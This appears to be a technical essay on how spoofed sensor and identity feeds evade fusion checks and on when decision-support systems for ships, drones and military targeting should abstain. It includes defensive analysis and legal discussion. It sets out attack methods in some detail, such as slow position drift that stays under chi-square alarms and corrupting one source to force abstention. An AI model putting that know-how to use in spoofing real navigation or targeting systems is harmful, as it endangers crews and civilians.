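Designers can list many of these dependencies in advance by tracing each report back to its receiver, clock, power supply and map data. The list will probably be incomplete, because some dependencies, such as a lidar's use of GNSS, appear only in the software.

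### Slow deception

A false report can also escape detection if it changes slowly enough for the track to follow it. Suppose a tracker receives a position every 10 seconds and moves its prediction by a fifth of each residual. The source's reported position drifts away from the truth by 10 m with each report. The track lags behind at first, so the residual grows until the correction keeps pace with the drift:

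average residual = drift per report / K = 10 / 0.2 = 50 m

After 100 reports, or about 17 minutes, the track is 960 m from the truth. A steady 50 m residual is hard to notice if the expected spread is 150 m on each axis. It raises the twenty-report total from an average of 40 to about 42, well below the 99 per cent threshold of 63.7.

The residuals still hold some evidence of the drift because they keep pointing in the same direction, but squaring them discards the direction. If the software instead averaged 100 residuals with their directions, normal noise would give an average with a spread of 15 m, and an average of 50 m would stand out clearly. But most trackers also estimate velocity, and they would come to treat the drift as about two knots of extra speed. The average residual would then fall back towards zero.

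Comparing the track with an independent sensor works better. After 17 minutes, a radar with a typical error of 250 m would place the ship nearly four times that distance from the track. The software has to use the radar's own reports, because a fused track may already have moved most of the way to the false position.

In 2020, Shen and colleagues drew attention to the problem in self-driving cars by showing that false satellite positions could gradually take over a fused position estimate while the other sensors' readings were temporarily less certain. Jung and colleagues later gave another example using a simulated drone, and Sabir and colleagues designed their detectors to catch this kind of gradual drift.

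### Attacks on the dominant sensor

A conflict between sources may also not show in the output if one source has nearly all the weight. At least a dozen of the 34 attack types that Zhang and colleagues list can affect a vehicle's behaviour only if the corrupted sensor dominates the fusion. The dominant sensor can be the lidar, camera, radar, GNSS receiver or motion sensor, depending on the vehicle and the task.

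Limiting a source's weight reduces the error from a false report but increases the error when reports are genuine. In the earlier example with radar and a broadcast position, a 500 m false offset moved the fused position by 499 m. Capping the broadcast's weight at half would reduce this shift to 250 m, but it would raise the typical error with genuine reports from about 10 m to 125 m. It is usually better to keep the efficient weights and compare the sources in a separate step before merging them.

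Comparing sensors is difficult when a neural network fuses their raw data, and false data from one sensor can determine the output even when the others are accurate. A designer can test for this weakness by falsifying one sensor's data, leaving the rest unchanged, and recording how often the output follows the false data. A network with this weakness can still be highly accurate on ordinary data, because it can perform well by relying heavily on whichever sensor is usually best.

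### Provoking a response

All the tests so far depend on conflicts in the data. An active check instead causes a change that reliable sensors should register but false data may not reflect. IFF works on a similar principle.

Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) apply the idea to a simulated drone in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*. When some sensors come under suspicion, the software adds small extra movements to the drone's normal commands. They assume the attacker knows the drone's equations of motion, its controller and its alarm threshold, and can therefore imitate a normal flight. But false data based on the normal flight will not include the extra movements.

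The software uses sensors it assumes are secure to calculate every position and velocity the drone could have. It stores this set as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape with flat sides that a computer can shift, stretch and combine quickly. It then uses the set to work out every reading that each suspect sensor could produce if it were working properly. A reading outside those limits shows that the sensor cannot be trusted.

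The software also calculates the readings it would expect under each possible attack. At each step, it chooses the extra movement that should best separate these readings from those of sound sensors. Once it identifies a compromised sensor, it drops any explanation in which that sensor is sound.

The simulated drone carried GNSS, lidar, an inertial sensor and a barometer, and flew a helical path with a radius of 80 m. Sixty seconds into the flight, the attacker began falsifying GNSS and lidar together. The drone visibly left its path, but the usual chi-square test raised no alarm. The active check then had 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each to expose the false sensors.

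| Attack strength | GNSS exposed | Lidar exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Step 17 (1.7 seconds) | Step 46 (4.6 seconds) |
| 0.9 | Step 7 (0.7 seconds) | Step 14 (1.4 seconds) |

The active check therefore detected a deception in which two sensors agreed with each other and the ordinary test failed. It caught the weaker attack only shortly before the time limit, so an even weaker one might have gone undetected, though it would probably also have moved the drone less.

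Tian and colleagues write that the attack in their simulation triggered no alarms, but also that detector outputs looked suspicious at 60 seconds, when the active check began. They don't explain what raised the suspicion. In practice, a system might have to run such checks at intervals, without waiting for a warning. The paper also reports no run with intact sensors, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The proof requires hard limits on sensor noise, but the simulation describes most of the noise by standard deviations, which don't set such limits.

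The movements may not be small either. The software could add an acceleration of up to 2 on each axis, presumably in metres per second squared, which is about fifteen times the 0.13 or so needed to follow the path's horizontal circle. Tian and colleagues calculated that a limit below 1.47 could not guarantee separation in advance and that one above 2.94 would. Their limit of 2 therefore worked in the simulation without that guarantee.

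The method also works only if the inertial sensor and barometer are reliable and the attacker does not copy the extra movements. An attacker who could track the drone from outside might add a false offset to its real motion. The false data would then show the expected response to those movements, so the software would have to detect the offset directly.

A traffic centre can test a ship's AIS position by asking the ship to change course. If radar shows the turn but the AIS track continues in a straight line, the AIS position is false or out of date. If both show the turn, the AIS position could still be wrong by a constant distance. The test takes several minutes and needs a cooperative crew, so it would be of little use against a fast or hostile object.

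### What a passed check is worth

Conflicting sensor reports are enough to justify a warning, but deception does not always produce a conflict. If the reports concern the same object and the sensors' error limits are correct, a conflict too large for those limits to explain proves that at least one report is false. With ordinary noise, a conflict is strong evidence of a problem but not proof. Reports that agree may all be true, or they may share the same false input.

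Suppose 20 of 1,000 tracks have false positions, and the checks catch 12 of them while also flagging 1 per cent of the other 980. The checks then flag about 22 tracks, of which just over half have false positions. Of the 978 that pass, eight have false positions, so a track that passes has a 0.8 per cent chance of a false position, compared with 2 per cent before the checks.

That reduction depends on the kind of error. If a common cause produced all 20 false positions and made every source agree, the checks would catch none. A track that passed would still have a 2 per cent chance of being false, and software that counted the agreement as confirmation would wrongly raise its confidence in all 20.

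## Abstention as a decision rule

After checking a track, the system still has to choose what to show the user. Suppose an aircraft approaches a warship and broadcasts an airliner's identity. The system can answer "airliner" or make a weaker claim, such as "aircraft, type unknown". It can also gather more data, for example with another radar sweep or a radio call, defer to a named officer, or show no label.

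With a weaker claim, the system withholds the type but still reports that something is flying there, which is enough for the officer to keep other aircraft clear of it. Silence is more ambiguous, because an officer who sees a track without a label can't tell whether the sources conflict, the software is still processing the data, or no source supplied an identity. Silence is suitable for contacts that nobody intends to act on, such as a fishing boat forty miles away.

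### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for choosing between an answer and a deferral in two papers on automatic recognition, in 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong label cost 1, a correct label 0 and a deferral d. If the most probable label has probability p, the system will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Deferring costs d whatever the aircraft turns out to be. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ d, which gives the rule:

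answer if p ≥ 1 − d

If a deferral is a tenth as harmful as a wrong label, the system should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent confident. If a deferral is a quarter as harmful, 75 per cent is enough. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which d, the relative harm of a deferral, varies from case to case. That suits a warship, where a deferral does more harm when the officer has ten seconds to decide than when she has ten minutes.

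The system only has to place the probability on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with d = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. But if a classifier reports 98 per cent and is right only 88 per cent of the time, a system with d = 0.1 will answer when it should defer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far from the true probabilities.

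Wrong labels also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose labelling an airliner hostile has a loss of 1, but labelling a hostile aircraft an airliner has a loss of 0.4, because other defences might still stop it. If a label has an 81 per cent probability of being correct, its expected loss is 0.19 for "hostile" and 0.076 for "airliner". When deferring has a loss of d = 0.1, the system should therefore defer rather than call the aircraft hostile, but it can call it an airliner.

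### Adding the chance of a false feed

Suppose the identity broadcast makes "airliner" 98 per cent probable as long as the broadcast is genuine. If the broadcast is false, it carries no information, and the probability falls back to the share of airliners among aircraft in the area, say 30 per cent. With s as the chance that the feed is false:

p = 0.98(1 − s) + 0.30s = 0.98 − 0.68s

| Chance that the feed is false (s) | Probability of "airliner" | Response if d = 0.1 | Response if d = 0.25 |
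|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.975 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.02 | 0.966 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.12 | 0.898 | Defer | Answer |
| 0.25 | 0.810 | Defer | Answer |
| 0.34 | 0.749 | Defer | Defer |
| 0.55 | 0.606 | Defer | Defer |

Incoherence affects the decision by raising s. If the earlier figures for checks on 1,000 tracks also hold for identity feeds, s is 0.02 before the checks, rises to about 0.55 after a failed check and falls to about 0.008 after a passed one. A failed check therefore makes the system defer instead of answering at either value of d.

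The classifier's confidence is 98 per cent in every row because the software calculates it as if the input were genuine. A designer who compares that figure directly with Chow's threshold is in effect assuming that s is zero. A better classifier hardly helps, because at s = 0.55, raising the 98 per cent to 99.5 would raise the true probability only from 0.606 to 0.613.

The 30 per cent base rate is probably too high when the deception is deliberate, since a real airliner has little reason to fake an airliner's identity. If only other types of aircraft broadcast false airliner identities, the probability would be 0.98(1 − s). At s = 0.25 that is 0.735, so the system should defer even with d = 0.25. The base rate fits better when interference corrupts everyone's broadcasts at random. The designer therefore needs to estimate who falsifies feeds as well as how often.

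The value of s also varies by place. Where 15 per cent of feeds are false, the probability is 0.878 before any check, and a system with d = 0.1 would defer every aircraft whose label is based on the broadcast, an outcome an attacker might want.

The other responses can be compared in the same way. Let s = 0.25 and d = 0.1, and suppose that "aircraft, type unknown" has a 99 per cent chance of being true and carries a loss of 0.05 when true, because it is less useful than a full label. Suppose the system can also check with certainty whether the feed is genuine. If it is, the system answers, with an expected loss of 0.02. If it isn't, the system makes the weaker claim.

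| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer "airliner" | 0.19 |
| Defer | 0.10 |
| Answer "aircraft, type unknown" | 0.06 |
| Check the feed, then respond | 0.03 plus the cost of the check |

The check is the best choice if it causes a loss of less than 0.03. Most of that loss is likely to come from delay, so the same check may be worthwhile for a ship an hour away but useless against a missile.

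### Setting the threshold from past cases

Designers rarely know all these costs and probabilities, so they often use past cases to decide when a system should abstain. Three common methods are selective classification, conformal prediction and learning to defer.

In selective classification, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a cut-off. Coverage is the share of cases in which it answers. A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the answers at each level of coverage. Suppose a system labels 1,000 tracks and gets 50 wrong. Withholding the 100 least confident labels removes 25 errors, withholding the next 100 removes 10, and withholding the next 100 removes 5. The error rate among the remaining labels falls from 5 per cent to 2.8, then 1.9, then 1.4.

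Abstaining more often typically brings diminishing returns. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), Chow showed in 1970 that the threshold d gives the slope of the trade-off between errors and abstentions. At d = 0.1, a label right at the threshold has a one in ten chance of being wrong, so withholding ten such labels prevents about one error.

The curve describes future performance only if future cases resemble the test cases. Suppose the system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 15 wrong, and someone then adds 100 spoofed tracks, each of which the system labels with 98 per cent confidence. If 70 of those labels are wrong, the error rate among answered cases rises from 1.9 to 9.4 per cent. Coverage rises from 80 to 82 per cent, so a supervisor who watches only how often the system abstains would see nothing wrong.

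Conformal prediction outputs a list of possible labels. In the "split" version, the designer sets aside, say, 99 labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. The software scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, and takes the 90th smallest score as its limit. For a new aircraft, it scores every possible label the same way and lists those within the limit. If the limit is 0.85, that means every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An aircraft at 60 per cent fighter, 30 per cent airliner and 10 per cent drone gets "fighter or airliner", which is a weaker claim of the kind described above.

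The list contains the true label at least 90 per cent of the time, even if the classifier is poor. This share is also called coverage in the literature, but it differs from the share of cases answered. The guarantee is an average over all cases. If a system answers only when the list has one label, and that happens in 60 per cent of cases, all the misses could fall among those answers, and up to 17 per cent of the answers could be wrong.

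The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the 99 earlier ones were equally likely to come in any order. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, write that the method relies "critically" on this condition. An attacker violates the condition by designing an input after the designer has set the limit. A fighter with a convincing false broadcast then gets the one-label list "airliner", and the guarantee does not cover this error.

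*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses total variation distance to bound how much the guarantee can weaken. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives a similar bound, but notes that the distance is impractical to estimate without the underlying probability densities. If a quarter of the tracks in operation are spoofed and none of the 99 were, the distance is at most 0.25, so the lists still contain the true label at least 65 per cent of the time. That figure is an average over all tracks, and the rate on the spoofed tracks could be zero. The bound can also be very loose. In an example in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026), it allows a loss of more than 100 percentage points, while a different measure of distance still supports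 a 90 per cent guarantee.

Several researchers have made conformal prediction more robust. Qian and Xing attack the set-aside cases before setting the limit, and find that the target can then hold over a range of attack strengths. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) extends the 90 per cent guarantee to altered inputs, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reviews other defences. Most of this work assumes that the attacker can change an input only slightly, which may suit altered images better than false identity messages, which replace one name with another.

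Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, accounts for human error as well as model error. The software learns to send each case to the person or model with the lowest expected loss, which is the chance of error plus a penalty for consulting them. If a model is wrong on 10 per cent of hazy images and an analyst is wrong on 4 per cent with a penalty of 0.03, the analyst's expected loss is 0.07, below the model's 0.10, so the analyst gets the case. If the analyst is wrong on 15 per cent, the model keeps it. Training such a system requires the experts' judgments on many cases, which *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats as an expense to limit.

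Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, point out that existing designs assume clean inputs. They show that an attacker can slightly alter an input to send the case to a worse decision-maker, or to one the attacker has chosen. Enough diverted cases can overload a person. Their defence trains the software on the worst change up to a fixed size, so it has the same limitation as robust conformal prediction. Spoofing causes a further problem if the analyst relies on the same false broadcast as the model, because the analyst's error rate on genuine data is then a poor guide to how often they will be wrong.

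### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee that doesn't limit how far an attacker can change an input. Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, any of which the attacker may have replaced. It works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
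2. Search for another rule that agrees with the classifier on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule remains.

The true rule always agrees with the training labels. If the classifier were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would not have stopped. The classifier therefore makes few errors on the inputs that are accepted. Most honest inputs are accepted because they resemble the training examples, on which all the rules agree.

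The guarantee depends on how flexible the rules are, which is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "faster than a certain speed" have a VC dimension of 1. For a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 inputs each for training and testing, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula shows that, with 99 per cent probability, the algorithm wrongly labels at most 5.9 per cent of the test inputs and rejects at most 5.9 per cent of the original honest inputs. With a million of each, both limits fall to 2 per cent. They also prove that no method can do much better in general.

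A 5.9 per cent limit is weak protection against rare spoofing, because it applies to the whole batch. If only 2 per cent of the tracks are false, the system could mislabel all of them without exceeding the limit.

The proof also assumes that the input determines the true label, and that the rule connecting them stays the same. That is reasonable for one of the paper's examples, illegal images, because legality there depends only on the image. But if a fighter copies an airliner's broadcast, speed and altitude exactly, the same input could come from either aircraft, so it no longer determines the label. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a version in which even the best rule gets a small share η of inputs wrong, and show that no method can then guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η. If 1 per cent of inputs are perfect imitations, errors and rejections could be around 10 per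 cent in the worst case. Adding a source the attacker can't control, such as an infrared camera, helps by making the two aircraft's inputs different again.

Rejectron also needs the whole batch before it decides what to reject, so it suits a daily review of ship tracks better than a decision about an approaching aircraft. Goel and colleagues introduced a version in 2024 for inputs that arrive one at a time. An attacker can insert inputs into an honest stream, and the system may abstain on any input. Every wrong answer and every abstention on an honest input counts against the system, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not.

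Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that a system that doesn't know what honest inputs look like must make on the order of √T errors over T inputs, even with a VC dimension of 1. In their proof, the attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks and makes one randomly chosen block honest. The system can't tell which block is honest. Each abstention has about a 1 in √T chance of falling in that block, and each answer has a similar chance of being wrong. Over T inputs, these chances add up to about √T.

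Knowing the honest distribution makes an enormous difference. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a method for that case. With a million inputs and a VC dimension of 1, their formula allows at most 48 wrong answers and an average of at most two needless abstentions. Without that knowledge, the total is on the order of 1,000. The designer can reduce wrong answers to around 32, but only by accepting around 32,000 needless abstentions. (These last figures ignore constant factors, and apply to an attacker who fixes the inserted inputs in advance.)

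Good records of normal traffic should therefore be valuable, although the method requires knowing the distribution exactly, which no record can provide. These results also assume that the input determines the label, so perfect imitations remain a problem. In the basic model, the system learns the true label after every input. Blanchard and colleagues extend their main results to systems that learn it only when they answer, but many operators never find out what a distant track was. Abstaining can also be dangerous when the track is an incoming missile.

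### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that building a detector that only has to notice false inputs is not much easier than building a classifier that labels them correctly. Suppose a detector labels an unaltered input correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. Then it is possible to build a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

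The classifier uses the detector's label whenever the detector accepts an input. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that input. The search must succeed, because the unaltered original is within range. Any accepted input it finds is within ε/2 of the altered input, and therefore within ε of the original, so the detector's label for it is correct.

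Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, and his proof holds for any proper measure of distance. If the distance is the number of sources an attacker has falsified, the factor of two matches the earlier gap between how many false sources software can detect and how many it can correct.

Tramèr used the proof to test published claims, not to build a practical classifier, since the search it requires is usually far too slow. He examined claims for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then available. One paper claimed 75 per cent accuracy against attacks of a certain size. That implied a classifier with the same accuracy against attacks half that size, where the best real classifier managed 30 per cent. The claims were implausible mainly because most researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and not on an attacker who adapts to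 the detector. Sabir and colleagues' tests of GNSS spoofing detectors on recorded drives also didn't include such an attacker.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, add limits on computing power. They prove that every classification task a computer of limited size can learn has at least one of the following. The first is a defence that holds against every attacker with roughly the square root of the defender's computing resources. The second is a single attack that fools every defender with roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, and that those defenders flag about as often as normal inputs. They consider either result good news, because a defender facing such an attack at least knows that trying harder is pointless. An officer in that position would still have to identify the aircraft, however, and the theorem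 doesn't establish which case applies to tracks.

### A targeting controller with no measure of spoofing

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose a software controller that decides how much of a military targeting process people must verify. They expect that in a major war, AI could find thousands of possible targets in satellite images faster than analysts could check them. A person always makes the final decision to fire, but the controller decides which earlier stages people must also verify.

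The controller takes two inputs, the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, each from 0 to 100. The designer defines overlapping ranges called low, moderate and high, so one value can belong partly to two ranges. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule assigns minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) human involvement, and the controller averages these values. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

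Suppose the classifier gives a spoofed track a hostile label with 98 per cent confidence. If the commander's risk tolerance is high, the rules require only minimum human involvement. AI then carries out every step except the last, and the first person to look at the case is the officer who authorises the strike. Moderate involvement might not help either, because a person has to inspect the classifier's output only if the confidence or a separate risk assessment misses a strict threshold, and 98 per cent would probably pass. The risk assessment could still stop a strike on a friendly aircraft if the picture of friendly forces is accurate.

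In terms of Chow's rule, the classifier's confidence corresponds to p and the commander's tolerance corresponds roughly to d, but nothing corresponds to s. Lowrance and colleagues mention spoofing as one cause of AI errors, but neither the confidence nor the tolerance measures it.

Replacing the classifier's confidence with the corrected probability would only partly help. At s = 0.25, the corrected figure is 81, close to the 80 that another example in the paper treats as 85 per cent high and 15 per cent moderate. If moderate confidence with high risk tolerance calls for moderate involvement, the average is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the controller still sets involvement to minimum. A commander who accepts high risk may want this, since the system would also answer at 0.81 under Chow's rule with d = 0.25. At s = 0.55, the corrected figure is 61, and the controller would move to moderate involvement.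 A person would then inspect the label, but only if the designer also uses the corrected figure for the strict threshold.

A separate input for incoherence would work better. Lowrance and colleagues describe their design as "extensible to more inputs", so a designer could add one, with a rule that a severe conflict between sources always calls for maximum involvement. Every active rule would then output 1, and high confidence could not pull the average down. The new input would still miss a deception that makes all the sources agree, so the controller would also need outside information, such as warnings of GNSS interference in the area. Lowrance and colleagues left experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how the controller performs even on genuine data.

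## What holding back costs, and when the law requires it

If a system abstains whenever its sources conflict, an attacker can silence it by making them conflict, which is much easier than deceiving it. With five independent sources, the attacker has to corrupt all of them to make them agree on a false position, but only one to make them disagree. The safeguard could therefore leave a warship's crew without identity labels just before an attack.

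### How an adversary can force abstention

Letting the system answer despite some disagreement among its sources makes it harder for an attacker to force it to abstain, but easier to make it give a wrong answer. The table assumes no noise and five independent sources, each able to fix a position alone.

| Sources that must agree before the system answers | Corrupted sources needed to silence it | Corrupted sources needed to make it accept a false position |
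|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The number of corrupted sources needed to make the system abstain and the number needed to deceive it always add up to six, so a rule that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Only more independent sources would raise the total.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that classifiers face a trade-off between normal performance and robustness to attack, however the designer chooses which inputs to abstain on. Suppose a system distinguishes airliners from fighters by speed alone. Airliners average 450 knots and fighters 530, each with a standard deviation of 20. One version of the system puts the boundary at 490 knots and always gives a label. A cautious version gives no label for speeds between 470 and 510. An attacker can shift a measured speed by up to 20 knots.

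| Outcome | Always answers | Withholds from 470 to 510 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, no attack | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Withheld labels, no attack | 0% | 15.7% |
| Most wrong labels an attacker can cause | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Most withheld labels an attacker can cause | 0% | 50% |

The cautious version is much harder to deceive, but it withholds about one label in six when nobody interferes. An attacker who only wants to make it withhold labels can do so for half of all aircraft.

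Some published measures of robustness leave out the harm done by abstaining. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) describes one that lets a classifier reject even very slightly altered inputs without penalty. Under that measure, a classifier that labelled 20 per cent of attacked inputs correctly, mislabelled 5 per cent and rejected the rest would score 95 per cent. The paper instead gives rejection a penalty that is greatest for an unaltered input and never increases as the alteration grows. That is reasonable if a heavily altered image is no longer worth labelling. It suits tracks less well, because a real ship still needs to be identified on the display however far a spoofer has moved its reported position.

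Training a classifier on attacked inputs can also make its uncertainty scores worse at ranking good answers above bad ones, even as its labels become more accurate under attack, according to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026). For example, a system might receive 1,000 attacked inputs and answer only the 500 it is most confident about. Before this training, it mislabels 400 of the 1,000, but only 25 of those errors are among its answers. After training, it mislabels 350, but 50 of them are among its answers. It makes fewer errors overall, but the error rate in the answers the user sees doubles from 5 to 10 per cent.

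*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that rescaling the confidence scores would not fix this, because it leaves the cases in the same order. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* proposes training the network so that an attacked input produces nearly the same evidence as the original. In principle, that should also make it harder to force the system to abstain, since the attacker has less control over the uncertainty. But like robust conformal prediction, the method assumes the attacker can make only limited changes.

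The attacker may also be an insider. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* considers a model operator who cannot be fully trusted and warns that people can exploit the mechanisms meant to make a model reliable. A dishonest supplier could make software overstate its uncertainty about one company's ships. Users could detect this only if they could compare the stated uncertainty with the sensor reports behind it.

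An attacker can force the system to abstain, but abstaining does additional harm only when the answer would have been good enough to use. The attacker has already damaged the data by the time the system abstains, and answering anyway wouldn't repair them.

That harm can grow quickly with the number of cases. If an officer needs two minutes to check a ship, one deferral is a minor nuisance, but a single spoofing signal that shifts the reported positions of a hundred ships would create more than three hours of work. A system that assigns a fixed penalty to each deferral would send the officer all hundred ships, because the penalty doesn't rise as the queue grows.

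### When the interference never stops

A crude rule can make a system withhold advice even when nobody is interfering with it. Suppose a traffic centre with 1,000 tracks withheld all its advice whenever any track failed a check. If every source were sound and each track passed 99.9 per cent of the time, the centre would still give no advice in 63 per cent of rounds. Real interference would raise that share, especially in places like the zones of persistent anomalies that the Georgia Tech researchers found.

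Operators who have to keep ships moving have a reason to switch off an abstention rule, and they may not switch it back on when the interference ends. A weaker rule that they leave on can therefore protect them better. If 20 tracks a day are false, a rule that catches 12 of them every day catches more overall than one that catches 18 but is off two days out of three, and so averages six a day.

### Ways to limit the damage

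The simplest improvement is to abstain only on the affected track. With the earlier figures for 1,000 tracks, the centre would withhold about 22 labels and show the other 978. It can narrow the abstention further by withholding only the disputed claim. If a ship's satellite position is false, its place on the chart is unreliable, but its radar still gives the range and bearing of nearby vessels, so the software can continue to warn of collisions.

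Recommendations that combine many tracks are harder to withhold in part, because one disputed ship can change the best route through a channel or the order of a target list. The software could work out its advice for each possible version of the disputed facts and withhold it only if the versions lead to different advice. If the same turn avoids a ship whether it is a ferry or a tanker, the conflict over its identity doesn't matter. But with 22 disputed tracks and two possibilities for each, there are more than four million versions to check. An attacker can also choose which track to corrupt, so a display with 978 good labels may still lack the one for the aircraft approaching the ship.

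A system can also fall back on sources that the interference cannot reach. A ship that loses its satellite position can use radar, landmarks or an inertial sensor, but these are usually less precise or less informative. For example, an inertial sensor with a constant acceleration error of 0.001 m/s² would be about 180 m off after ten minutes. The fallback may also depend on the corrupted source, as lidar sometimes does on GNSS. And if an attacker can deceive the fallback more easily than the full system, they may be interfering in order to force the switch.

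Requiring a conflict to persist before the system withholds anything removes many false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks with 60 false alarms a minute, requiring three failures in a row would leave about nine a day, if errors were independent. But the third failure comes 20 seconds after the first, during which a ship at 15 knots moves about 150 metres and a missile at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres.

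The system also needs a rule for resuming, or its labels will flicker. If it waits for ten consistent reports in a row, an attacker can keep it silent with one false report in every ten. A system that resumes when eight of the last ten reports are consistent would be harder to keep silent this way, but it might also resume during an intermittent deception. If the system abstains only after three conflicts in a row, an attacker can keep it from abstaining by pausing after every second conflict.

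The system can also report the interference itself. A message such as "Satellite positions of 12 ships near the harbour have disagreed with radar since 14:10" is more useful to a watchkeeper than "No identity available", because it gives her a reason to distrust other positions in the area, use radar and warn nearby ships. It also reduces the benefit to the attacker, whose attempt to hide one ship has alerted everyone. But the report can't establish whether the cause is an enemy, a military test or a fault, and it doesn't identify the disputed ship. An attacker could also provoke such reports to draw attention away from somewhere else.

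### When waiting is cheap and when it is dangerous

These measures reduce unnecessary silence, but some conflicts will remain unresolved when someone has to act. The right default then depends on the action.

An attacker can often delay a planned strike without losing much. If intercepted radio messages suggest that a building is a headquarters but recent images suggest that it is a school, another day of observation may do little military harm, whereas a mistaken strike cannot be undone. Withholding the recommendation is therefore a sensible default, although the attacker has more to lose by waiting when the target is a mobile launcher that may leave within the hour.

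Defence against an incoming missile is different because doing nothing can also kill people. If an unidentified object flying towards a warship has a 30 per cent chance of being a missile that would kill 40 of the crew, holding fire leads to 12 expected deaths. Firing leads to 1.4 expected deaths if the only other possibility is a friendly fighter with a crew of two, but 140 if it is an airliner with 200 people on board.

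If only deaths are counted, the ship should fire at a probability above 5 per cent in the first case and above 83 per cent in the second. The calculation assumes that an interceptor always hits, and it excludes the ship's other defences and the law. Even so, it shows that using a single confidence threshold for every track would be a mistake. A label such as "missile or airliner" would also be more useful here than "unknown".

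When the system abstains from identifying an object, it should still warn the crew about the object's movement. It can report that a fast object will reach the ship in 40 seconds and that the sources conflict on what it is. The crew can then radio the object, turn the ship and prepare the ship's defences before they have to decide whether to fire. Those steps are reversible and give the sensors more time to collect data.

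The effect of abstaining also depends on who starts the action. If a person has to order a strike, a missing recommendation normally means nothing happens. If software starts the action and a person only monitors it, withholding a label may not stop the action unless the designer has made it do so. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the military adopts such systems, they would need to pause the action as well as withhold the label when sources conflict.

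ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a US memo signed on 28 September 2026 directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. The memo covers approvals and does not change the existing rules on operational use. Under it, officials who reject a request must give a signed explanation. A similar requirement would suit decision-support software, which could record why it withheld a label and which reports conflicted.

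### The legal rule on doubt

The law of armed conflict sets a default for some of these decisions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider them one. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action must presume that it isn't.

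Article 57 adds a duty to take precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. A conflict between sources is a reason to check further. A planned strike usually leaves time to do so, but much less is feasible when an officer has 40 seconds.

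These duties fall on people and states, not on software, so the Protocol doesn't require a decision-support system to abstain. A system that displays "headquarters, but sources conflict" could serve an officer just as well as one that withholds the label. A system that hides the conflict is worse, because an officer who sees a confidence of 98 per cent when the corrected figure is 61 may not realise that there is any doubt to resolve.

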